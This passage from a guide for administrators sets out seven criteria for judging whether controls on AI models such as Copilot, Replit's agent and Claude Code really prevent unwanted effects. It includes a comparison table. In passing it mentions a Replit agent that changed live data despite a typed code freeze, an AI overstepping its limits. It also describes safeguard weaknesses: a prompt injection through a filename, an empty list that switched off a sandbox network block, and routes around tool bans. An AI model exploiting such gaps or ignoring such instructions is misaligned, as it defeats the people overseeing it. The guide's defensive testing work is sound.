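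The reference monitor's requirements are the best of the three guides for choosing a control, because they concern what the control does. The vendor's promise matters once someone finds a flaw, since customers usually can't repair the product themselves. Reasonable reliance is mostly useful afterwards, when people argue about who was responsible.

### Seven criteria and a check for each

An administrator can combine these views into a set of questions to ask about any setting. The administrator should run the tests on a spare computer, using a harmless file instead of a private one.

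1. The vendor states a goal and an adversary. To check this, he can try to write the guarantee out in full, naming who can't cause which effect by which routes. If he has to guess who the control should stop, he should assume that it only prevents accidents.

2. The control covers every route to the effect. He lists each tool, command, connected service and second app that could produce the effect, and tries it through each one. A setting that passes in the main chat window may fail in a phone app or an agent mode.

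3. Software outside the model enforces it. He tells the model to attempt the forbidden action and looks in the log for a refusal by the harness, the operating system or a server. A polite refusal in the chat isn't enough, and neither is a single test. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a planted instruction that worked on some attempts but not others.

4. The party that the control confines can't change it. If the control confines the assistant, he asks the assistant to edit the relevant settings. If it confines an employee, he tries from that employee's account, and also checks whether the employee has administrator rights.

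5. The control fails closed. He breaks it on purpose, for example by removing a component it needs, emptying a list or leaving a value blank, and then tries the forbidden action again. An empty list once switched off the network block in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, and this is the only check of the seven that would have been likely to find it.

6. The vendor has committed to repairing it. He looks for the control by name in the vendor's servicing criteria or bug bounty rules, and for a phrase such as "defence in depth" in the documentation. Past fixes are a good sign, but they aren't a promise.

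7. Someone repeats the tests after updates. Product updates can change which tools a rule covers, and a new connection can add a route. He can keep the tests as a short written list and run them after each update.

Passing all these tests is much less informative than failing one, and doesn't prove that a control will hold. Even hundreds of trials without a failure can't rule out a small failure rate, and they provide little evidence about new kinds of attack.

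The table applies the first six criteria to five settings, each judged against the effect its user would probably want to prevent. The table omits retesting because it depends on the customer. "Test" means an administrator would have to test the setting to find out.

| Setting and unwanted effect | Goal and adversary stated | Every route covered | Enforced outside the model | Confined party can't change it | Fails closed | Vendor will repair it |
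|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned Copilot Chat (staff open the chat) | Goal only | No | Nothing enforced | Test | Test | No |
| Code freeze typed to Replit's agent (agent changes live data) | Goal only | No | No | No | No | No |
| AppLocker rule against the consumer Copilot app (staff use Copilot) | Goal only | No | Yes | Administrators can | Test | No |
| Managed rule denying Claude Code's Bash tool (model runs commands) | Goal only | Partly | Yes | Administrators can | Partly | Past fixes |
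| Claude Code's sandbox, turned on with default settings (commands send files to unapproved sites) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Past fixes |

The AppLocker rule applies to only one app, so staff can still use Copilot in a browser. The rule against the Bash tool stops every call to that tool, but an MCP server might supply another tool that runs commands. The Bash rule scores "partly" for failing closed because Claude Code won't start if the managed settings file is badly formatted, but will start if the file is missing.

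The sandbox scores only "partly" for enforcement outside the model because, in auto mode, a classifier can approve a new site or let a command run without the sandbox. Administrators can improve its scores considerably by making Claude Code exit when the sandbox won't start, forbidding retries outside it, and limiting commands to a list of sites they choose. Permitted sites could still pass data on to others.

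Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because one open route is enough for a leak, however well the control does on everything else. How much a low score matters also depends on the adversary. An AppLocker rule is adequate for staff who open Copilot out of habit, and Microsoft's refusal to service AppLocker matters only if one of them is determined to get round it.

None of the five would let the accountant promise a client that the assistant can't send out a private file. On a Windows computer, she would come closer by keeping the file in a separate user account that the assistant can't use. Microsoft names the separation between users as a security boundary, states its goal and intends to fix flaws in it. The operating system enforces that separation whatever the model does. Her administrator could check it by asking the assistant to open the file with each of its tools. When she wanted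 an invoice summarised, she would have to copy it to a place the assistant can read, and the boundary would no longer protect the copy.
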